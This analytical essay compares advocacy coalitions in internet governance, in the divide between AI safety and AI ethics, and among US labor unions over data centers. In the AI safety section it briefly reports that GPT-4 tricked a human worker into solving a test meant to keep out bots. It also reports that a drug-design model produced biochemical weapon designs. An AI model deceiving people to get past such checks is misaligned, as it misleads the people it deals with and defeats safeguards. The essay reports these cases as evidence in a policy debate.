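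The two sides disagree about less than their rhetoric suggests. The Just Net Coalition wants "ongoing and deep participation" by non-governmental groups, which satisfies the second multistakeholder premise. The remaining question is whether these groups should also have an equal share in decisions. The first premise, about expertise, does not require an equal share, because governments can consult engineers without giving them a vote. The case for an equal share depends mostly on the third premise, that somebody has to check governments.

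The best reply to the Just Net Coalition is that a UN body would, in the name of democracy, give power over the internet to many governments that nobody freely elected. Elected governments can't always be trusted with that power either. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed mass surveillance by the United States and Britain.

The Just Net Coalition's best answer is that rules can bind governments too. It called for judicial oversight of surveillance and a guarantee that no country could cut another off from the internet. It also argued that not deciding is itself a decision. When companies and governments block each other, the arrangements that the most powerful companies and governments have already made stay in place.

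Defenders of multistakeholder governance can also reply that most of its forums only discuss or recommend, so companies do not really vote on public policy. The coalition feared that this would change. Its statement in Intellectual Property Watch's *The Caravan Has Set Out For Neo-Liberal Capture Of Global Governance* (2014) quotes a World Economic Forum report that proposed a multistakeholder institution for online privacy, copyright and crime, where government's voice would be "one among many, without always being the final arbiter".

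Each side has the better case on some subjects. There seems to be little reason to require companies' consent to rules on how governments tax them or what they may do with personal data. The Caucus, however, had good reason to fear a body for managing domain names in which governments could bargain over who stays online. Governing different subjects differently might have satisfied many people on both sides, but they mostly argued about the internet as a whole.

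Some activists rejected both positions. The organisers of the 2014 Internet Governance Forum in Istanbul turned down every workshop proposed on censorship in Turkey, and activists held an "Internet Ungovernance Forum" nearby. According to TechCentral, the activists thought civil society's participation in the official forum gave it legitimacy it did not deserve.

### The NETmundial Initiative

The dispute over companies soon became a dispute over specific seats. In April 2014, after Snowden's revelations, Brazil hosted the NETmundial conference in São Paulo, where governments, companies, engineers and civil society agreed on principles and a roadmap for internet governance. On 28 August, ICANN, the World Economic Forum and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which oversees Brazil's domain names, presented a follow-up, the NETmundial Initiative, in Geneva. In the World Economic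 Forum's *How can we safeguard the future of the internet?*, ICANN's chief executive promised "an emphasis on action". The Initiative would seek solutions to problems that the Internet Governance Forum only discussed.

CircleID (2014) reported that the launch ended in "significant dissent" from civil society. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network, had declined its invitation. APC complained that the organisers had released information only after a leak, and that business participants far outnumbered those from civil society. It also doubted that the World Economic Forum, which big companies largely finance, would produce solutions that challenged those companies' interests. Yet APC saw some value in reaching business leaders who had never taken part in these debates, and it offered to spend six months helping to improve the Initiative.

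In November the organisers announced a council of 25 people from four sectors and five regions, with permanent seats for themselves. They also offered the Internet Society a permanent seat, but it refused because it objected to any single platform for internet governance.

A coordination group was responsible for civil society's reply. Several networks had set it up in 2013, mainly to agree on appointments to outside bodies. Its founders included the Caucus, APC and Best Bits, a network of groups working on human rights online. Ian Peter, the group's independent chair, announced in *FYI* (2014) that the Just Net Coalition had joined that August. He called the group a "coalition of coalitions" and said it would not make policy. Groups with opposing views could therefore belong to it, but it now had to decide whether to fill seats that one member thought nobody should take.

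The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, urged it to refuse. They argued that groups with no power except moral persuasion are always tempted to attach themselves to powerful institutions. They also claimed, without naming anyone, that the people who favoured joining were those likely to get seats. This claim may have been unfair to people who believed they could do good on the council.

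They also wrote that the organisers would pick some of civil society's five representatives themselves, but a reply under the article corrected this. The coordination group had won an agreement to examine all the nominations and recommend one candidate for each region. The group and the organisers would then discuss any disagreement and try to reach rough consensus. This was a real concession compared with 2006, when the UN had chosen as it pleased.

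The group decided to take part. Its letter, which Peter published in *CSCG Letter to Transitional Council re NETMundial Initiative* (2014), admits to "very significant misgivings". It set five conditions:

- The full council should discuss and approve any permanent seats.
- The Initiative should not be used to legitimise existing inequalities or to stop civil society from seeking reform.
- The São Paulo roadmap should stay open to change.
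- The Initiative should strengthen the Internet Governance Forum.
- Civil society would review from time to time whether taking part was worthwhile.

The Just Net Coalition refused on principle, and the letter said that the others respected its decision. In its own statement, the coalition described the Initiative as a corporate takeover of global governance and accused the groups that joined of abandoning democracy and social justice. Compromise was difficult because any civil society member on the council would lend it legitimacy, whatever conditions were attached.

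On 22 January 2015, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, the Just Net Coalition and 25 other organisations announced a rival "Internet Social Forum" and a plan to write a People's Internet Manifesto. A hostile commentary in CircleID raised the possibility that governments were behind some of these groups, but its only evidence was a colleague's word. It also pointed out that a project meant to unite the internet community seemed to have divided it further.

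The Initiative lasted less than two years after its presentation in Geneva. APC's executive director and a Human Rights Watch official joined its council. The communiqué from the council's February 2016 meeting in Madrid confirmed that the three founders' funding would end on 30 June (ITRealms, 2016). According to an observer's account reproduced in Domain Mondo (2016), the US official Larry Strickling asked at the meeting, "if nobody wants NMI, then why do we persist?" The council discussed a second phase without permanent seats for the founders, but it never happened.

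The Just Net Coalition was right that the Initiative lacked legitimacy, but its fear of a corporate replacement for the UN proved exaggerated. The Coalition's refusal probably did not decide the outcome. The Internet Society's rejection did more harm because the Initiative needed the technical community. A sympathetic account in CircleID (2016) adds that governments had extended the Internet Governance Forum's mandate in December 2015, so the Initiative's supporters no longer needed a fallback.

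The groups still worked together. In October 2015, APC and the Just Net Coalition were among the organisers of a meeting in New York, which Best Bits advertised, to help civil society take part in the summit's ten-year review. Like CAN and DCJ at the climate talks, they could cooperate on access without agreeing on what governments should decide.

### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 review

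In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital cooperation. They consulted companies, engineers and civil society but negotiated the text themselves. This procedure was close to what the Just Net Coalition had asked for, although the compact also endorsed multistakeholder governance of the internet.

At the summit's twenty-year review in 2025, civil society again had two main blocs. The Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS, with 25 members, promoted human rights and "multistakeholderism". *GDJF inputs to Zero Draft* describes the second bloc, the Global Digital Justice Forum, as organisations from the global South and their northern allies who wanted to return "digital power to all peoples". The Forum differed from the Just Net Coalition in that it also included trade unions, cooperatives and feminist groups, but it had a similar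 focus on structural justice. Its contact person, Anita Gurumurthy, directed an Indian organisation that had helped to launch the Internet Social Forum.

On 4 November both blocs and ICANN's Noncommercial Stakeholder Group issued a *Joint Statement on WSIS & Human Rights* (2025), asking governments to acknowledge the importance of human rights throughout the review's outcome document. Nobody had to give up anything to sign, because the Just Net Coalition's 2014 principles already included free expression and limits on surveillance. According to the notes in the version APC published, the statement covers "only certain concerns related to human rights", and the rest are in each coalition's separate submission.

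The joint statement therefore left the question of who should decide to the separate submissions. Sixteen days later, the digital rights coalition GDRC-WSIS (2025) issued its own statement calling for stronger human rights and "multistakeholder visions". Keeping the disagreement out of the joint statement was a sensible way to cooperate, and more honest than a vague compromise on corporate power. But it gave governments no common civil society position on the subject that had divided these groups for a decade.

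Money also remained a sensitive subject. The Just Net Coalition had wanted NGOs that take part in policymaking to disclose their funding. *Rebalancing Power* (Legorreta and Anjum, 2025) describes a civil society project, "Shaping the WSIS+20 Review for a Unified Internet Multistakeholderism", which ICANN supported with a grant. Legorreta and Anjum disclosed the grant, and it does not prove that ICANN influenced anyone's views, but ICANN had an obvious interest in the review's outcome. Groups without such support find it harder to take part. Mabika and Emenogu, who gathered responses from 91 organisations and experts, found that participation from the global South was disproportionately low, partly for lack of money, and that the growing number of forums strained small organisations.

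Governments adopted the outcome document by consensus on 17 December 2025. It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, as the technical community and much of civil society had wanted. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that many governments were "equally unhappy" with the text. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) notes that the document does not try to resolve every issue raised during the review.

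The document also reaffirmed the 2005 definition of internet governance. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* describes this definition as the basis of the multistakeholder model. But in 2014 the Just Net Coalition had welcomed very similar wording about "respective roles and responsibilities" because it read the phrase as reserving public policy for governments. Both sides could support the phrase in 2025, as before, because governments still had not said what the roles were.

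## The division between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety groups and AI ethics groups both want AI to be "responsible" and "trustworthy", but they disagree about what these words require. They had disagreed for several years before 2023, when an open letter, a hostile response to it and a one-sentence statement brought the dispute into the news.

### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output and liability for the harm AI causes. The letter collected 31,810 signatures.

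To support its claim that AI posed profound risks, the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the ethical problems of large language models. The paper's authors included the linguist Emily Bender, along with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both led research on AI ethics at Google. Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru.

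All three criticised the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell complained that the letter rested on questionable assumptions and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Bender wrote on Twitter that the letter, though presented as a warning about AI's dangers, fed the hype about it.

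The Future of Life Institute responded on 31 March with *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff had written the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first learned of it when asked to sign. The institute had settled its demand before recruiting supporters, as the founders of Stop Killer Robots did. But it had also cited work by people who did not support the demand, which gave them good reason to say so in public.

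On 30 May a second safety group, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition". They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made a very strong claim about the danger but called for no specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and keep training models. The pause letter had called for a specific action, which is one reason people argued about it, including [some who shared its signatories' fears](#).

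### Four objections to talk of extinction

The critics make four claims, and one can accept some without accepting the others. Alex Hanna and Bender make all four in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

The best-known objection is that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Legislators, journalists and funders have limited time and money, and they cannot spend the same hour or dollar on both a hypothetical catastrophe and an algorithm that discriminates today. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco firms held off regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, and on this view AI firms do it by flooding the debate with possible future risks.

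Safety groups reply that advocates can address both present and future harms from AI. The Future of Life Institute called the two "not mutually exclusive" and pointed out that it had supported European legislation as well as American action against misleading claims about AI. The Center for AI Safety said it was crucial to deal with the harm people already suffer. These replies are good evidence of what the groups intend, but their warnings could still unintentionally divert attention from present harms.

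The second claim is that warnings of extinction benefit AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and staff. Executives get to lead the debate on regulation and may obtain rules that only large firms can afford to follow, while awkward questions about copyright and surveillance are put off. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

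The institute answered that the laboratories' stated goal is to build AI as capable as people at almost any task, and that success would have profound consequences, though it acknowledged that it might be wrong about the timing. The objection is much stronger against the extinction statement, which required nothing of its corporate signatories, than against the pause letter, which asked companies to stop their most valuable work. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers would like safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits companies, whether or not the risk is real. That seems an easy concession for a safety group to make.

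Critics also say that talk of a danger to "humanity" obscures the particular people AI harms now. In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender mention wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and the badly paid, often traumatic work of labelling data. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related complaint on behalf of the global South, where misinformation had done damage in Kenya and other countries before current language models existed.

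These critics had some grounds, because the pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs but not discrimination. Nine days later, in answers to questions, the institute listed discrimination and bias first among the harms it found "deeply concerning". Safety groups can also reply that a catastrophe would hurt poor and marginalised people along with everyone else, but this does not help people the police arrest by mistake today.

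The last claim is that the fear of extinction rests on speculation. Hanna and Bender call much of the research behind it "junk science". They criticise a 155-page Microsoft paper that reported signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, and point out that outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims because the company would not describe its training data. They also compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That part of their argument is much weaker now that models do demanding intellectual work. But people will not necessarily lose control of a capable system, so the fear of extinction still needs a separate argument.

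The institute argued that no law of nature prevents such systems, and that there were already warning signs. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead, and OpenAI had documented GPT-4 tricking a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, added that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either. None of this shows how likely extinction is. The two sides partly disagree about how much evidence people need before acting on a very large danger, and more data may not settle that.

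According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, and think ethics researchers dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. They resent hearing their concerns described as a fetish or a pseudo-religion. They also object to "TESCREAL", an acronym some critics use to link AI safety to a group of ideologies they trace to eugenics. Ethics researchers complain that safety researchers have called their subjects "pet issues", and that employers have punished people for raising them.

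Bristow and colleagues present all this as a pair of stereotypes and stress that many people fit neither. The subject was so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and did not name the people who had commented on their draft. Such insults matter to a coalition because its members have to sit in meetings together, and a compromise on policy does not make them forget what was said.

### Testing the diversion claim

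*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public worry less about present harms. Its three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

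The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-value because they tested many hypotheses at once.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
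| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and mostly left their worry about immediate harms unchanged or slightly higher. The exception was the second experiment, where worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42, as the diversion claim predicts. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the third experiment, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

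This is fairly good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present, but it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The participants were volunteers on a survey website who read five headlines once, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage do. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, quotes Hoes as saying, more cautiously, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

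The design also leaves out diversion that could happen when newspapers choose what to print, because Hoes and Gilardi chose what each group read. If an editor drops a story about a biased hiring system to make room for one about extinction, readers never see the first story, so their concern about bias might not fall, but it would not grow either.

Public concern is also a poor guide to whether AI safety takes money and legislators' time away from AI ethics, because people can worry about both even when funding or time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Suppose a foundation gives ethics groups $10 million a year. If warnings of extinction attract a new donor who gives $5 million to safety groups, the ethics groups lose nothing. If the foundation instead moves $5 million of its own money to safety groups, the ethics groups lose half of that funding. A survey of public concern could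 produce the same results in both cases.

Finding out whether warnings about catastrophic risk drew attention away from AI's present harms would require comparing grants, hearings and bills before and after 2023, and estimating what would have happened without the warnings. The obvious examples suggest different answers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, while the British government's summit at Bletchley Park the following month focused on catastrophic risks. This difference may be partly due to format, since it is easier to add a topic to an order than to a two-day summit.

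Safety groups also have a practical reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern more. If safety groups talk more about these harms, their messages will overlap more with those of ethics groups. The two may also compete for the same journalists and donors, as Bush and Hadden's theory of crowded fields would predict.

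### How far apart the researchers are

Two studies have measured the division in academic research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

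Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scored 0.75. They counted a paper as pure safety only if it scored 1 and as pure ethics only if it scored 0, which gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They classified authors the same way, using all their papers, and linked any two who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper.

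They found that 83.1 percent of links stayed within one field. For safety researchers taken alone the figure was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a link between the fields counts once in the total and once against each field. The percentages imply that for every 100 links between the fields there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

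- Safety: 277 of 377 links, or 73.5 percent
- Ethics: 214 of 314 links, or 68.2 percent
- Overall: 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent

If these researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of the links would have stayed within one field, rather than 83.1 percent. The fields are therefore clearly separate. But this calculation has no category for mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller must have left their links out or assigned each of them to one side. Half of the researchers who published more than once had used both vocabularies, so the population is less divided than the links alone would indicate.

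Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people, but most of the concentration they found arises because a few prolific people hold almost any research network together. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5 percent lay on 88.1 percent. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the paths and the top 5 percent on 86.4 percent.

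Their evidence on distance is also mixed. Chains of at most five co-author links connected 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. But such chains connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are more cut off from one another than from safety researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers contain instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classified 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned both fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field.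 Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring cannot show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on making image recognition more robust has no particular reason to discuss racial justice, but they would still score it as disengaged. The 32 hostile papers are probably better evidence about the quarrel. They make up less than 1 percent of the total, so the quarrel seems to take place mostly outside formal research, on social media and in the press.

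Neither study measures advocacy. People who have never written a paper together can sign the same letter to a legislature, and co-authors can disagree about a bill. Lobbyists, organisers and digital rights lawyers seldom publish at machine learning conferences, so most of the people who would have to run a joint campaign do not appear in the data. Co-authorship is still indirect evidence about advocacy, because coalitions often grow out of existing social ties and campaigners rely on researchers for advice. A direct test would map joint statements, shared funders and staff who move between organisations, much as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen did for disarmament.

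### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Two years before the pause letter, Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed a way for the two sides to cooperate. It borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on a practical question without agreeing on the underlying reasons. One of its examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The method suits cases where a problem is urgent and the deeper disagreement will not end soon.

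AI ethics and AI safety advocates could both support rules on publishing AI research that others could misuse. Ethics advocates may support them because criminals could exploit vulnerable people, and safety advocates because of the long-term danger of developing advanced AI in the open. Both groups also have reasons to want limits on military AI, protection against disinformation, and controls on technology that lets the authorities manipulate what people see and believe. The American pure food campaign similarly drew support from groups that wanted the same rules for different reasons.

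Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. They most want to avoid agreement on a vague principle. They contrast a certification scheme that specifies safety tests, and so obliges somebody to act, with a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI. Conflationary alliances begin with agreement on statements of the second kind. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" result, since the groups stop debating their differences and get no policy in return.

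Their case for cooperation assumes that a united community has more influence on policy. They cite a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers, which they think reduced that field's influence, and two successes: the 1975 conference on the safety of genetic engineering and the scientists' campaign for limits on missile defences. These examples illustrate the assumption but don't test it, because they did not look for united groups that failed or divided ones that succeeded.

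Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with research problems the two fields already share. Evaluation is probably the most promising. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that methods for detecting whether a model believes a statement may detect something else, such as the word "not". A joint account of what a test can prove would help both fields and any coalition that wants a law on testing. Without one, the coalition would have to trust companies' own results.

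Another shared problem is that one side's safeguards can interfere with the other's. For example, methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have made some models treat marginalised groups worse. Researchers could study such conflicts together without agreeing about extinction risk. The two fields seldom combine their technical work. None of the 59 papers that connected them dealt with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

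There is also a case for keeping the two communities separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that separate groups can pursue different lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute, and that different priorities and sources of funding may make a merger impractical. They also acknowledge that confrontation can expose assumptions that polite cooperation would hide. Stix and Maas do not want a merger either. For advocacy, the main advantage of separation is that a group can make a strong demand without the other side's consent, as Climate Justice Now! did on carbon markets. The disadvantage is that a government can quote one side's criticism as a reason to ignore the other.

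Cooperating on specific demands avoids much of this trouble. An early example came in October 2023, within months of that year's quarrel, when the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter asking for three US policies to address both present and future harms.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gave the two sides a more demanding opportunity to cooperate, because it covers discrimination and surveillance as well as the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that it had supported the Act and a companion proposal on liability, and presented both as ways to address present harms. Bristow and colleagues' examples of "broad church" collaboration include an open letter that asked the EU to cover general-purpose AI (models with many possible uses) in the Act.

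This shows that people on both sides could want the same law, but it is weak evidence of a joint campaign. Bristow and colleagues do not describe who organised the letter or how its supporters worked together. The evidence would look much the same if groups had lobbied separately for the same clause, which is at least as plausible.

Later proposals to delay the Act should have made joint work easier. Keeping the agreed dates is a narrow demand that a digital rights group worried about police surveillance can make alongside a safety group worried about loss of control. But the demand is simple enough for each group to make alone. Opposition from both sides would therefore be little evidence of coordination unless they had drafted a text together, divided up meetings with members of the European Parliament, or agreed to refuse a deal that protected only one side's part of the law. An agreement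 to refuse such a deal would be the strongest evidence, because a government that wants to delay the Act has an obvious reason to offer that deal.

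## Labor unions and the data center boom

AI companies can offer separate deals too, and in 2026 several powerful American unions made agreements with them. Any AI coalition would want the unions' support because they have so many members. The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, has 63 member unions that represent about 15 million workers.

In 2025 these unions seemed close to a common position. Mills Rodrigo's *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (2025) reports that most of them said AI could raise productivity and benefit society, as long as workers had a say in where and how employers used it. Kung Feng of UC Berkeley's labor center, who had analyzed unions' public statements, saw "a lot of cohesion around worker voice". But workers who agree on wanting a say might still use it for different ends, as when an electrician asks for more data centers and a bookkeeper asks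 for fewer.

### Different jobs, different interests

AI could replace drivers outright. The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million workers in the United States and Canada, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. They and their allies twice got a bill on self-driving trucks through California's legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times, and Colorado's governor vetoed a similar one in 2025. Autonomous-driving companies reply that human drivers cause too many deaths to justify keeping them once the technology is safer.

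Actors and writers worry more that studios will use AI to copy them. After long strikes in 2023, the actors' union won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas, and the writers' union won limits on how studios may use AI on scripts. Both unions bargained with the companies that employ their members, so they did not need a new law.

Office workers have less protection, because the AI models run in data centers can already do much of their work and few of them will be hired to build a data center. Arthur Wheaton, a labor specialist at Cornell University, thinks it is a mistake to expect unions to agree. "One loses, the other might gain," he says in Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026).

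### Why the building trades want data centers

Construction spending explains much of the split. According to Mills Rodrigo's *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (2026), spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Spending over two years passed $133 billion, or about $5.5 billion a month. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June was nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier.

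The last figure probably matters most to the unions. If offices and factories were also booming, an electrician who lost a data center job could move to another site, but in a shrinking market there may not be one. Construction workers can earn high hourly pay and still go months without steady work, so they have good reason to value a long run of large projects. These figures measure spending, not union jobs, and some of the money goes to materials and non-union labor. But the boom has clearly brought work to some union branches. Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which covers Northern Virginia, has taken on hundreds of new apprentices, and its members work many more hours.

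The unions have turned this shared interest into formal agreements. In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for the Stargate campus in Michigan, a data center complex for Oracle and OpenAI. Tech companies gave construction contracts to union labor, and the unions became some of the most active opponents of data center moratoriums.

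In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new data center construction until federal safeguards were in place. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists unions of nurses, university professors and flight attendants among the bill's supporters. Their members do not build data centers, so they would lose little work during a pause, but Local 26 might have to send apprentices home.

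By October the electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance to fight moratoriums. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes a coalition of building trades unions and businesses, apparently the same one, as promoting "common-sense" regulation of data centers. The partners can disagree about what counts as common sense, and about what AI will do to office jobs, as long as they all want construction to continue.

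The disagreement reached the newspapers in August, when Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, argued in the *New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. In September Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in *The Guardian* that labor must unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible.

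Slaiman and Turner each had a reasonable case for their own members. Turner's request was harder to grant because electricians would have to give up work they could count on now to prevent uncertain losses in other unions. It would also do little good for Local 26 alone to refuse to build in Virginia, because developers could hire other workers or build in another state, and office workers would face the same software. Only a broad moratorium would avoid this problem, and that is what the building trades are most determined to prevent.

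### The AFL-CIO's choice

The AFL-CIO has concentrated on workplace rules. It has asked state legislatures to stop employers from using AI to surveil workers, and to require human oversight when AI makes health care decisions. Unions in California were pressing for similar protections in September, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

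This is a sensible choice for a federation with such different members. No data center moratorium would satisfy both the electricians and the nurses, but both can support limits on surveillance because neither group would lose jobs. Such rules are narrow, but a legal ban on an employer practice is still a strong demand.

The federation has been more cautious about data centers themselves. Mills Rodrigo blames this on disunity and thinks labor is missing an opportunity, since seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their own area. Unions may have less to gain than this opposition suggests, because many local opponents worry about water, noise and electricity bills. A developer who solved those problems could win some of them over without protecting any office jobs. But unions that sided with residents would at least have had allies in places where labor is weak.

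Mills Rodrigo points out that much of workers' financial future also depends on AI's success, because AI companies' valuations are holding up the stock market. Even an office worker who wants strict limits on AI might therefore lose some savings if those limits worked.

### The teachers' agreement with AI companies

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, made its own agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. The companies promised a combined $23 million over five years for free AI training for teachers, including a new centre in New York called the National Academy for AI Instruction.

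On a favourable reading, this gives teachers influence. Schools are adopting AI anyway, and teachers who understand it can judge which uses help their pupils and which to refuse. Teachers need training. Adam Aguilera, a teacher in Washington State who worked on an AI report for the other large teachers' union, the National Education Association (NEA), said that schools were far behind in educating people about the technology. A union that runs the training can also raise teachers' concerns directly with the companies.

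The other reading is that the union now depends on companies it may need to oppose. The companies are paying to teach teachers about a kind of product they sell, and the union's leaders may hesitate to criticise them if that would put the academy at risk. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Sanders presented the moratorium bill, but later said the union did not support a national moratorium. Her statement fits this reading but is weak evidence for it, because she may have had other reasons, such as avoiding a quarrel with the building trades.

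The money comes to about $2.50 a year for each AFT member. That is small for the union as a whole but could still be most of the academy's budget, so the amount does not settle the question either. It would be more useful to know who writes the lessons, whether they cover reasons not to use AI, and whether the union could pay for the academy if the companies stopped funding it.

The agreement also gives teachers less control than the actors and writers won. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic do not employ the teachers, and the training these companies fund does not require school districts to consult anyone before buying software. To win that requirement, the union still has to bargain with districts or persuade legislatures. A union can also reach an agreement with an AI company without taking its money, as the actors' union did with the video app Sora to crack down on content that uses actors'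 likenesses.

### The permitting act of 2026

In September 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to make it easier to get permits for power plants, pipelines, transmission lines and other infrastructure. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) calls it "very much a data center bill", even though its text is mainly about other things, because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Unions had to decide whether to support, oppose or ignore the bill.

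The Act does several things:

- It limits the scope and length of federal environmental reviews, and the time that opponents have to challenge a project in court.
- It protects permits that the government has already issued, which renewable energy companies wanted because the Trump administration had obstructed their projects.
- It expands federal authority to approve large transmission lines and oversee utilities' planning.
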